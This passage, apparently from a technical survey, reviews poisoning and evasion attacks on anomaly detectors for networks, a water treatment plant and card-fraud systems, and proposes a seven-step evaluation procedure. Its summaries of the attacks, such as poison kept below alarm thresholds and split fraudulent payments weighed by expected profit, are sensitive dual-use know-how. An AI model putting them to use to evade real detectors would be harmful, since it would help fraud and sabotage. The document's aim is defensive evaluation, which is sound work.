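Rubinstein's team found that giving PCA more directions didn't stop these attacks. Their defence, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), replaces ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. For example, the traffic measurements 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 1.4. If an attacker raises the last one to 40, the variance jumps to 113, but the median distance from the median, a robust measure of spread, stays at 1.

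With moderate amounts of poison, the ordinary PCA detector did little better than guessing, while ANTIDOTE remained far more reliable. Robust statistics don't protect against an attacker who can alter most of the measurements, because that attacker also controls the median. Robust statistics can also make a detector slow to accept real changes, since a legitimate new pattern looks like a set of extreme values until it becomes common.

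### Contamination in deep detectors

Training data can contain attacks even if nobody has tried to poison the detector. For example, an intruder may already be in the network when the operator starts collecting data. This contamination usually does less damage per record than deliberate poisoning, because nobody has picked the records for their effect on the model.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) measured how contamination affects six neural-network detectors. They trained each one on normal traffic, then repeated the training with randomly chosen attacks mixed in at 5%, 8% and 12%. They report the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, averaged over 20 runs. The table shows results for NSL-KDD, an older collection of network traffic, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a newer and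 more realistic one.

| Detector | What its anomaly score measures | NSL-KDD, 0% / 12% contamination | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 0% / 5% / 12% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 94.1% / 81.1% | 63.0% / 53.1% / 42.0% |
| DUAD | Reconstruction error, after filtering the training data | 91.7% / 91.5% | 67.5% / 56.5% / 43.7% |
| NeuTraLAD | How consistently the network recognises altered versions of a record | 94.4% / 82.1% | 61.7% / 49.1% / 24.8% |
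| ALAD | Reconstruction error in the features of a second network | 89.4% / 83.7% | 49.5% / 39.8% / 35.0% |
| DAGMM | How rare the compressed record is | 86.0% / 77.7% | 41.7% / 30.4% / 15.9% |
| DSEBM | A learned "energy" that is high for unusual records | 93.4% / 78.5% | 32.9% / 32.5% / 31.8% |

DUAD is the only one of the six designed to clean its own training data. It repeatedly sorts the records into clusters and trains on those with little variation, assuming that attacks vary more than normal traffic. This worked almost perfectly on NSL-KDD. On the newer data, where some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, DUAD lost 24 points, more than the plain autoencoder did. The filter is therefore a reasonable defense against accidental contamination by obvious attacks, but it would probably do little against poison designed to look normal.

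DSEBM's stable scores on the newer data are not a sign of robustness, because they had little room to fall. Judging from the proportions of normal and attack records in the test, flagging every record would have given an F1 score of at least about 33%.

These results may also understate the damage in practice, because Nkashama and colleagues chose each alarm threshold using labelled attacks, which most operators don't have. An operator might instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores. If 12% of the training records are attacks and most of them score highly, that threshold will fall among the attacks, and the detector will miss most of them even if it ranks every record correctly.

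Nkashama and colleagues also contaminated the autoencoder's training data with a single type of attack. Adding 1% botnet traffic (traffic from a group of hijacked computers) cut the autoencoder's F1 score from 63% to 53%, about as much as adding 5% mixed attacks did. The autoencoder then detected no botnet traffic. An attacker who knows which attack will come later can therefore do much more harm per record than chance contamination would.

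This poisoning was still crude, because the researchers put existing attack records straight into the training data. Discarding records that raise alarms might have kept some of them out. A more careful attacker would design records that raise no alarms.

### Poisoning a water plant's detector

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who controls one sensor in a water treatment plant and wants to report a low water level when the tank is full, so that the controller keeps filling it. The autoencoder that monitors the plant receives the same false reading and would normally raise an alarm. Unlike Erba's attacker in the previous section, this one can't send separate, harmless-looking readings to the detector, because the false reading itself causes the damage.

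The attacker therefore poisons the training data beforehand so that the detector will accept the false reading. The detector retrains on recent data but leaves out anything that raised an alarm, so the poisoned readings must stay below the threshold. After retraining, the detector must accept the final attack and must not raise alarms on normal data, because those alarms would alert the staff.

Kravchik and colleagues compared two ways to find suitable poisoned readings, both of which assume full knowledge of the detector. One uses gradients to calculate how each poisoned reading would change the trained network. The other, simpler method moves from normal readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that the detector does not flag. The gradient method usually did better on artificial signals, but it had no advantage on data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built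 for research. An attacker who can train a copy of the detector may therefore not need the gradient method.

The poisoning was meant to hide seven attacks in the SWaT data. When the detector read two consecutive measurements at a time, the simpler method hid all seven, using 1 to 11 poisoned samples. When the detector read 30 at a time, the same method hid six, using 5 to 39.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) had earlier reported that an autoencoder detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. Part of the contrast may arise because the later detectors modelled only three or four of the plant's 51 signals at a time. But ensembles that looked robust to evasion have often failed against stronger attacks, and the autoencoder may likewise have looked robust because the poisoning attacks tested on it were too weak.

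The attacks are still hard to carry out. Each poisoned sample has to follow the signal's normal cycle, and on the artificial signals the attacker often needed several times as much poison as original training data. Injecting that much takes a long time, during which staff might notice the poisoning or the plant might change enough to undo it.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences, the first of which was a lower alarm threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. Two attacks that changed the readings gradually needed only one or two poisoned samples at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.1 they needed more, and many attempts failed. Thresholds as low as 0.05 caused no false alarms on the SWaT data, so the original setting was looser than necessary. A plant with noisier sensors might not be able to lower the threshold as far.

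The second defence was to give the detector longer sequences, so that each false reading had to fit with more of the readings around it. The F1 score for detecting all the SWaT attacks fell only slightly, from 0.85 with single measurements to 0.83 with sequences of 30.

The third was an ensemble of two autoencoders, one for short sequences and one for long ones, which raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. The attacker had to shift both models without triggering an alarm from either. For one attack on an artificial signal, this took 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 against the short-sequence detector alone and 5 against the long-sequence detector alone. Those 62 samples contained about six times as much data as the original training set.

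This is encouraging evidence for combining detectors, but it comes from only two sizes of attack on artificial data. Kravchik and colleagues also tested the pair only against the simpler poisoning method. The gradient method had usually worked better on these signals, so a stronger attack might need far fewer than 62 samples.

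## How should an anomaly detector be tested against an adversary?

A test should copy the conditions in which the detector will work, where the operator has no labelled attacks, the training data may already contain some attacks, and the attacker reacts to the detector. Published tests often miss some of these conditions. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. More than half had a threat model that was at least partly unsuitable.

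### Step 1: Describe the attacker

The evaluator should first decide whether the attacker wants to lower the scores of harmful records or to cause false alarms by raising the scores of harmless ones. A test that combines both goals can misrepresent either attack.

Suppose the scores of normal records are spread evenly between 1 and 3, attacks score 5, the alarm threshold is 4, and an attacker can move any score by 1.5. If the attacker lowers the attacks' scores to 3.5, all of them get past the detector, but ROC-AUC stays at 100% because they still score higher than every normal record. If the evaluator also raises the normal records' scores by 1.5, half of them exceed 3.5 and ROC-AUC falls to 50%, even though no more attacks get past the detector.

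Altering normal records is a fair way to test a false-alarm attack if the attacker could really alter them, for example through malware on customers' phones, but not to test evasion by someone who controls only their own records. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) altered only the attack traffic in its tests of supervised intrusion detectors. Evaluators of anomaly detectors can do the same and report false-alarm attacks separately.

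A test should also state what the attacker knows, because Mohus and Li found that this greatly affects how well attacks on unsupervised models work. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge for detectors that guard an image classifier, and the same levels suit anomaly detectors. An attacker with zero knowledge doesn't know the detector exists. One with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and features and has to build a copy of it. One with perfect knowledge also knows its architecture, training data and output.

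### Step 2: Train and set the threshold without labelled attacks

An operator can set a threshold using normal records alone. *PASA* (2024), a method for detecting adversarial inputs, sets thresholds that give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on harmless validation data, then applies them unchanged to the test data.

Other evaluations choose the threshold using test labels. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) compares twelve detectors, each at its own best threshold. This treats the detectors alike, but an operator without labels could not find those thresholds.

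Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, show how far such choices can change the results. They tested a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, on KDDCUP, an old set of simulated network traffic. Attacks make up about 80% of these records, so researchers commonly swap the labels and treat ordinary traffic as the anomaly. The table shows four ways to score the same kind of detector. The second and fourth columns follow from the proportions in the data.

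| Protocol | Anomalies in the test data | F1 score | F1 score if every record raised an alarm | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on the training data | 20% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Anomalies left over from training added to the test, threshold set on the test data | 55% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The same, with fewer normal test records | 83% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| The same, with the threshold that gives the best F1 score | 83% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

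The detector ranked records equally well in all four cases. Most of the rise in F1 came with the larger share of anomalies, and an F1 score of 0.94 is little better than the 0.91 from flagging every record. Choosing the best threshold added 0.03 here and 0.02 on each of two other datasets. Exactly equal precision and recall can be a sign that the threshold was set with test labels, because the two are equal when the evaluator raises as many alarms as there are anomalies.

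The evaluator must also keep the same threshold before and after the attack. Suppose the threshold is 10, frauds score 14, and the attacker lowers their scores to 8. The detector now misses all of them. An evaluator who chose a new threshold of 7 on the altered data could report that the detector still catches every fraud, with a few more false alarms. A bank could not make that adjustment, because it would not know the attack had happened.

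Training on examples of the attack also inflates results. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, 2022) compares three detectors of adversarial images, each trained with and without adversarial examples. Adding the examples raised ROC-AUC from 0.776 to 0.835 for one detector and from 0.712 to 0.772 for another, but only from 0.873 to 0.884 for the paper's own method, which examines the paths an image takes through a neural network.

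That comparison covers one network, one image collection and one type of attack, and the detectors look for adversarial images, not anomalies in general. The version without adversarial examples may also have benefited from them indirectly, because Goibert and colleagues tuned every method's settings and, on a harder image collection, adapted them to each attack. Evaluators should therefore fix a detector's settings, as well as its threshold, before seeing any test attacks.

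### Step 3: Contaminate the training data

An evaluation that trains only on records known to be normal gives the detector cleaner data than most operators have. Nkashama and colleagues used some attacks to contaminate the training data and others for testing. They kept the proportions of normal and attack records in the test the same at every contamination level, so changes in test scores reflected the training data.

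Three of their detectors had F1 scores between 93.7% and 93.8% on KDDCUP after training on clean data. At 12% contamination, NeuTraLAD scored 82%, the plain autoencoder 70% and DAGMM 41%. A test on clean data would not have shown these differences. But the labels were swapped here too, so the figures are better evidence about contamination in general than about detecting attacks.

A realistic level of contamination depends on the attack. Stolen cards may make up a tiny share of payments, while an attack that floods a network can make up much of its traffic. Evaluators should test several levels, starting from zero. They should also run one test where all the contamination is the same type as the later attack, since even 1% botnet traffic in the training data was enough to hide botnets from the autoencoder.

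### Step 4: Attack the whole pipeline

The attack should target the score the operator uses and pass through every stage a real record would, including feature extraction, rescaling, the model and any rule that combines scores. An attack on the model alone can miss weaknesses in the earlier stages. For example, Atif and Ali cap extreme feature values at the 99.9th percentile of the training data. If a bank did this before running an anomaly detector, a million-dollar transfer could look the same as one at the cap.

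*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes an adaptive attack through all the stages of an image detector. One stage makes small random shifts that have no usable gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation of that stage to compute the gradient and averages over ten random shifts at each step. The table gives ROC-AUC for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

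| Image collection | Unaltered images | One-step gradient attack | PGD with 20 steps | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 97.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| ViSA | 89.5% | 73.3% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

Testing only with ordinary PGD would have overestimated ROC-AUC on MVTec AD by nine points. On ViSA, PGD did slightly better than the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack used more information about the defence, so it probably hadn't found the best changes. Evaluators should try several attacks on each record and count the detector as evaded if any of them works.

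Evaluators should also vary how much the attacker changes each record. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which cause as many errors as possible within a limit, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error. Against an anomaly detector, a minimum-norm attack would find the smallest change that brings each harmful record's anomaly score below the detection threshold. Evaluators can then plot the detection rate for every budget.

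Simple checks can show that an attack is too weak. If the attacker can change a record without limit, detection should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the record with a normal one. A gradient attack should also lower anomaly scores more than random changes of the same size. If it does not, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking or a bug.

### Step 5: Check that altered records are valid and harmful

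The evaluator should turn each altered record back into a real packet, file or payment request and run it through the system again, because even a slightly altered record may be impossible to produce or may no longer do harm. Mohus and Li found that most attacks on unsupervised models limit the alterations only by some measure of distance. Atif and Ali acknowledge that some of their altered traffic may be impossible to produce. When Bunzel and Siwakoti converted their disguised packets back into real ones and ran them through the system again, most of the disguise disappeared.

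The evaluator also has to decide what to do when an altered anomaly is no longer anomalous. Cao and colleagues assume that their changes are too small to turn a defective product into a normal one. This is reasonable for changes that nobody can see, since a defect such as a scratch is still there. It is less reasonable for payments, where the changes can be large.

Suppose a thief who planned to spend $5,000 at an electronics shop instead spends $40 at the cardholder's usual supermarket. The detector does not flag the payment because it is ordinary for that customer, but it is still theft. Counting it as a full success for the attacker would ignore that the loss fell by more than 99%. Leaving it out because it looks normal would also be wrong, since a thief could steal $4,000 with 100 such purchases.

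Evaluators can test a fraud classifier against fixed labels because a stolen payment is fraud no matter how ordinary it looks. Whether a record is anomalous, however, depends on the other records and on the features the detector uses. Evaluators of anomaly detectors should therefore define harm separately, for example as money stolen or computers infected, and report how much harm the attacker can still do after disguising the record. If a harmful record has become identical to legitimate ones in every feature, the detector needs new features, because no change of algorithm can tell them apart.

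### Which anomalies to include

Nobody can collect a representative sample of all anomalies, because the category includes attacks not yet invented. A test set contains only known anomalies, and these can differ a lot between sources. The two network datasets that Atif and Ali used have almost no attack types in common, and only the broad category of denial-of-service attacks appears in both.

Evaluators should report results for each attack type separately and keep some types out of all design decisions. In tests by Nkashama and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on clean data detected fewer than 40% of attacks in each of several types, including infiltration of a network from the inside. An average over all types would hide this weakness, which an attacker could exploit by choosing one of those types, without disguising anything.

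The test data can also contain accidental clues. In one of Atif and Ali's datasets, attacks and normal traffic came from different machines. Each packet has a time-to-live counter whose value depends partly on the sender's operating system, so a model could learn to recognise the machines instead of the attacks. Even without this counter, a model trained on that network had an F1 score of 0.997 there but only 0.05 on a second network. Removing seven more suspect features raised the second score to 0.81 and left the first almost unchanged. The model was a supervised classifier, but the designer of an anomaly detector could also choose features that work only because of such clues.

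### Step 6: Report what the operator will experience

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are attacks, and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It normally detects 90% of attacks, but evasion cuts this to 20%.

| | Without evasion | With evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 90 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| All alarms | about 1,090 | about 1,020 |
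| Alarms that are real | 1 in 12 | 1 in 51 |

The total number of alarms falls by only 6%, so the analysts might not notice that the detector has stopped catching most attacks.

Many detectors also have a false positive rate above 0.1%. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 warning about false alarms in intrusion detection and finds that most machine-learning detectors still have a false positive rate of around 1%, with rare exceptions reaching 0.1%. At 1%, only about 1 alarm in 112 in the example would be real, even without evasion.

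ROC-AUC can hide most of this damage because it averages over all false positive rates, including many too high for any operator to tolerate. Rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. Suppose evasion cuts detection from 90% to 20% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the ROC curves with and without evasion are the same from 1% upward. If the curves are roughly straight between these points, ROC-AUC falls by less than 0.004.

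Arp and colleagues found a similar effect with real detectors. They compared Kitsune, the ensemble of autoencoders described earlier, with a simple method that raises an alarm if the number of packets in a ten-second window is unusual. On a recording of the Mirai botnet, Kitsune had a ROC-AUC of 0.968 and the simple method 0.998. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple method detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune 88.2%, so Kitsune missed about 30 times as many. The simple method's success suggests that this attack was too conspicuous to be a demanding test.

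Researchers disagree about which single measure to use. Fourure and colleagues prefer ROC-AUC because F1 and PR-AUC change with the share of anomalies in the test data. Arp and colleagues recommend precision and recall for rare attacks, but warn that these also mislead if the test data contain too many attacks. They suggest calculating ROC-AUC only up to the highest false positive rate the operator can accept.

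Reporting the detection rate D at a fixed false positive rate F avoids both problems. If π is the share of attacks in an operator's own data, the operator can then calculate

precision = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

The evaluator should also report the false positive rate measured in the test, because it may differ from the intended one. In Atif and Ali's evasion test, a fine-tuned language model had a false positive rate below 1%. When they trained it on one network and ran it on another, the rate reached 78%. Measuring a low rate reliably takes a lot of normal data. *PASA* uses 1,000 harmless samples per test, which would produce only about one false alarm at a rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, 100,000 samples would produce about 100 false alarms, typically enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% of its value.

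Time to detection matters as well. If each malicious record independently has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker gets four records through on average before the first alarm. In practice the alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works once may keep working. The evaluator should therefore run whole attacks and report the time, the number of records and the loss before the first alarm. The evaluator should also count the time analysts take to reach that alarm, especially if 50 of every 51 alarms are false.

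### Step 7: Repeat the test as the detector retrains

Because a single test does not show what happens to a detector that keeps learning, the evaluator can replay the records in the order they arrived, retrain the detector on the operator's schedule, and let the attacker add some records in each round. The detector should train only on records that the operator would have kept in real use.

Keeping the records in chronological order prevents a mistake that Arp and colleagues call temporal snooping. If the evaluator shuffles the records first, the detector can learn from traffic that arrived after the traffic it is tested on, and new behaviour looks easier to judge than it is. The order also matters when testing against gradual poisoning, such as the boiling frog attack.

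If the operator recalculates the alarm threshold after each retraining, the evaluator should do the same, using the operator's rule and no attack labels. After every round, the evaluator should measure how well the detector catches the planned attack, how many false alarms it raises and how much poison the attacker has used. A second run without the attacker shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

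### How published tests compare

None of the studies in the table covers all seven steps, but each provides a part of the procedure that others could copy.

| Study | Useful part of the test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nkashama and colleagues | Several levels of contamination | Used part of the labelled test data to set the threshold |
| Cao and colleagues | Attacked five different types of image detector in the same way | Altered normal images too, and relied on ROC-AUC |
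| Erba and colleagues | Varied the attacker's knowledge and ran a live test on a water network | Tested evasion but not poisoning |
| Bunzel and Siwakoti | Turned altered inputs back into real packets | Tested their new detectors only against an attacker unaware of them |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Retrained the detector on poison that had to stay below the threshold | Tested the pair of detectors only against the simpler poisoning method |

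### Worst-case or realistic attackers?

Arp and colleagues recommend testing with white-box attacks wherever possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. An operator cannot predict what a future attacker will know, because employees change jobs and a vendor may sell the same detector to many banks. A detector that withstands a strong white-box attack should also withstand attackers who know less, but one tested only against weak attacks may fail against stronger ones. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite a study in which Carlini and a co-author designed new attacks that broke all ten adversarial-image detectors they tested.

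One argument for testing against realistic attackers is that every detector may fail a worst-case test. When they all fail, as the five image detectors that Cao and colleagues tested on toothbrushes did, the result does not help a factory choose between them. Real attackers may have only a few attempts, see no scores and control only some of the features. Defending against changes they could never make can also reduce accuracy on ordinary records, as adversarial training did for one of those image detectors. The operator might stop more crime by spending the money for that defence on reviewing more alarms.

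Much of this disagreement goes away if the evaluator treats the attacker's knowledge and capability separately. A leak can increase an attacker's knowledge overnight, but limits on what the attacker can change often last longer. For example, an intruder who knows how a detector works still cannot send packets whose timestamps run backwards. The main test should therefore use a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the detector but can make only valid changes that preserve the attack's harm. Further tests with less knowledge and fewer attempts can then show how much protection secrecy and query limits add.

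Evaluators may also make wrong assumptions about what an attacker can change. If they treat a feature as fixed when an attacker can easily change it, they will overestimate robustness. They should repeat the test with each doubtful limit removed in turn. If detection drops sharply when the attacker can fake one more sensor's readings, for example, the operator knows to protect that sensor first.

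## What can a fraudster see, change and afford?

Someone with a stolen card can usually see only whether each payment goes through. They can choose the amount, the time and the merchant, but they can't change the cardholder's past purchases, and any attempt may get the card blocked. A realistic test of a fraud detector has to include these limits, as well as the delays in the bank's checks.

### How a payment passes through the bank's checks

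The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, part of an online textbook, describes five layers of control. The payment terminal and blocking rules work within milliseconds, before the bank authorises the payment. A rule might refuse any online purchase made from a new device above a certain amount. Scoring rules and a trained model then assess the payment in near real time and can block the card to prevent further fraud. The last layer is a team of investigators.

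If the model runs only after authorisation, a fraudster learns little about it from a successful payment. The payment has passed the terminal and the blocking rules, but the model may still block the card a minute later. The bank then loses the first payment but prevents the next one.

Other systems combine the model's score with rules. In *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, the model estimates the probability of fraud. Rules based on that score and the payment's features then accept the payment, decline it or raise an alert. Staff can switch rules on and off at any time. A fraudster whose payment fails therefore can't tell whether the score or a rule caused this, or whether the same payment would fail tomorrow.

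*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the bank first asks the customer about an alert, and passes it to fraud specialists if the customer doesn't respond.

Investigators have time to check only a few payments. Carminati, Santini and colleagues assume in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that a bank can inspect about 1% of its transactions. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Its alert threshold therefore depends on the day's other payments, so a score that raises an alert on a quiet day may not raise one during a wave of fraud.

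The bank's investigators label the payments they check. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) points out that labels for the vast majority of payments arrive only later. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports this delay on a real system, which blocked only 1% of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

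Finally, the bank retrains its model. The 2018 system combines two classifiers, one trained on investigators' recent findings and one on the delayed labels. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), which covers fraud investigations, the findings can also lead to new rules, and checking a random sample of payments helps find frauds that the current models miss.

The table shows what someone who has only a stolen card can observe.

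| Stage | What the bank does | What the card thief can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal and blocking rules | Accepts or refuses the payment | The answer, but not the reason |
| Model | Calculates a score | No score, but perhaps a declined payment or a blocked card |
| Alert | Contacts the customer or an investigator | Nothing |
| Investigation | Checks a small share of payments | The card may stop working hours or days later |
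| Retraining | Updates the model and rules | A pattern that used to work may stop working |

### The FRAUD-RLA threat model

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, describe the card thief's position formally. They divide the features of a payment x into three groups:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u).

The attacker controls the features in x_c, such as the amount, and knows but can't change those in x_k, such as the card number. The attacker doesn't know the features in x_u, which include the card's payment history.

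The detection system f combines fixed rules with a trained model. It gives f(x) = 0 if both accept the payment and f(x) = 1 if either rejects it, in which case the bank also blocks the card. In each round the attacker sees x_k, chooses x_c and learns only the value of f(x). The attacker's aim over t_max rounds is to

maximise Σ [1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u)],

which is the number of accepted frauds.

The attacker cannot practise, because every query is a real payment. Trying new kinds of payment may reveal a better pattern but uses up cards, while repeating the first pattern that works may mean missing a better one. The paper's attack manages this exploration–exploitation trade-off with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards).

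The attacker may know how the bank computes its features, but not the trained model's weights or the card's history. A skilled criminal could obtain either, but Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues argue that few could do so for enough cards to threaten the whole system. This attacker is weaker than the white-box attacker recommended in the previous section for the main test, but many more criminals might be able to carry out an attack of this kind.

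The formula counts accepted frauds regardless of amount, so a payment of €1 counts as much as one of €1,000. The model also uses new known and unknown features in every round, so the attacker's earlier payments never affect later ones, as they would on a real card.

### Which features can the fraudster change?

A fraudster submits a payment, not a row of features, and the bank's software computes many of the features from earlier payments.

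| Kind of feature | Examples | How the fraudster can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for this payment | Amount, time, merchant | Directly |
| Fixed by the stolen account | Card brand, age of the account | Only by using another account |
| Computed from the account's past | Purchases in the past day, average amount in the past month | By making more payments or waiting |
| Computed from the merchant's past | Recent share of frauds at that terminal | Only with many payments there or control of the terminal |

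Even the first group has limits. A thief who makes bank transfers must send the money to an account that the thief or an accomplice controls, so Carminati and colleagues treat only the amount and time as values the thief can choose freely. One of their features records whether the customer has paid the recipient before, and the first transfer to the thief's account will always count as a payment to a new recipient.

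Their other features include counts, totals and averages over the past hour, day, week or month. The software can calculate these for all of a customer's transfers, or only for those to one recipient or from one internet address.

Suppose a cardholder has made one purchase of €50 today, and a thief wants to spend €900. The thief can make one purchase or three of €300 each. The table gives the features for each payment, and the daily figures include that payment.

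| Feature | One payment of €900 | First of €300 | Second of €300 | Third of €300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €900 | €300 | €300 | €300 |
| Purchases in the past day | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total in the past day | €950 | €350 | €650 | €950 |
| Average in the past day | €475 | €175 | €217 | €238 |

Splitting the purchase lowers the amount and the average but raises the number of purchases and leaves the daily total unchanged. Whether this helps the thief depends on which features the detector uses. The thief could spread the payments over three days to keep the daily figures low, but the monthly total would still rise by €900, and the cardholder would have more time to notice.

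An evaluator who edits only the first column can create an impossible record. If the amount were lowered to €300, the record would still show two purchases totalling €950, although the earlier one was €50 and the total should be €350. Carminati and colleagues note that an attack on computed features often has no matching payment that a customer could make. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes such payments as extremely hard or even impossible to find. The evaluator should therefore alter the payments and let the bank's software recompute the features after each one.

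### Why a small change means little

Image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel so that a person still recognises the picture. A small numerical change to a payment record has no comparable meaning, and a fraudster may be unable to make it.

*Foe for Fraud* (2025) illustrates the problem with an attack that disguised a fraudulent card payment. Most of the payment's features came from PCA, which replaces the original details with combinations of them. The attack changed each of these features by about 2.2 and the time by 2.2 seconds, from 48,884.0 to 48,886.2. *Foe for Fraud* concludes that the attack targets abstract features rather than raw transaction details. A simpler explanation is that the same numerical limit applied to every feature, since 2.2 is a large change for a PCA feature but a negligible one for a time in seconds. A thief could easily wait an hour before making a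 payment, but can't directly set a PCA feature, which may mix the amount with details that only the bank controls.

Some features also have to agree with one another. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a set of robustness tests for financial models, use the standard formula for a monthly loan instalment:

instalment = L·r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1],

where L is the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of €10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about €332. An attack that lowers the instalment to €299 without changing anything else produces an invalid record. Lowering the loan to €9,000 as well makes it valid.

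An attacker may be unable to produce a record even if it would be valid. A loan application with a better credit history could satisfy every formula, but the applicant can't edit the credit bureau's records. *FraudBench* therefore checks validity and attacker control separately. Its budget limits how much the rescaled features change, not how much money the attacker spends, and Zeng and colleagues describe it as a stress test rather than a complete model of what an attack costs.

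Profit is a more natural limit. Suppose the single payment of €900 has a 50% chance of success, so the thief can expect €450. If each payment of €300 has an 80% chance and the first failure ends the attempt, the thief can expect

€300 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³) ≈ €586.

If each payment has a 60% chance of success, the expected amount is only €353. Splitting the purchase helps the fraudster only if it makes each payment much less suspicious. A full calculation would also subtract the price of the card and the loss from reselling the goods.

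Altered images have to look harmless to people, but people never see most payments. *FRAUD-RLA* therefore doesn't require the fraudster's payments to resemble their originals, and a fraudster may have no original payment to preserve anyway. Cartella and colleagues, among others, do include a human check, measuring how similar altered records would look to a human operator. This check matters only for payments that reach an investigator through an alert, a random sample or a customer's complaint, so an evaluator should apply it only to those.

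### Few attempts and late answers

If a black-box attack took 1,000 payments and the bank declined half of them, blocking the card each time, the fraudster would lose 500 cards. Many attacks designed for image classifiers would repeat much of this search for every new input. A fraudster needs to find a pattern early that works on many cards, so *FRAUD-RLA* measures the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, counting the failures made while learning.

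Even an answer of "accepted" or "declined" can mislead a fraudster. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues note that investigators may still block a card after its payment is accepted. Suppose a fraudster tries a new pattern on 100 cards, and the bank discovers those cards at the speed measured on the real system above. After an hour, 99 of the cards still work, so the pattern looks excellent. After a day, only 70 do. The fraudster can judge the pattern more accurately by waiting longer, but by then the bank may have changed its rules or retrained its model.

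*FRAUD-RLA* leaves out this delay. Immediate answers help the attacker learn, but immediate blocking prevents the attacker from using a card several times before the bank reacts. An evaluator can add the delay by deciding on each payment immediately and setting a later time to block each card.

A fraudster with more money can avoid some of these limits by buying more cards. With an unlimited supply, they could use each card only once, learn quickly and ignore later blocks. Real supplies are limited, and Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues leave open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. Until this is known, evaluators should report results for several numbers of cards instead of one.

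### Different attackers, different powers

Not every fraudster is a stranger with a stolen card. The table compares five kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | What they can see | What they can change | Can they poison the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of stolen card data | Card details and whether payments succeed | Amount, time and merchant | Rarely, because cardholders dispute the payments |
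| Criminal with malware on a customer's device | The customer's past payments and balance | Payments in the customer's name | Yes, if the frauds stay undiscovered until retraining |
| Insider at the bank | Possibly the whole detector | Depends on their access | Yes, if they can alter records or labels |
| Group with many accounts | Those accounts' histories and the results of many payments | Payments and, over time, the accounts' past behaviour | Yes, especially where data are scarce |
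| Dishonest borrower | Their own application and its result | Income, loan purpose and other self-reported details | Hardly, when acting alone |

All five can attempt evasion, although an insider may need an accomplice to make the payments.

Real fraudsters' behaviour gives some support to the assumption that a stolen-card attacker can't see the card's history. *FRAUD-RLA* cites earlier work in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud on a new card. But they might have been able to see the history and had no reason to use it, and they could change their methods if detectors improved.

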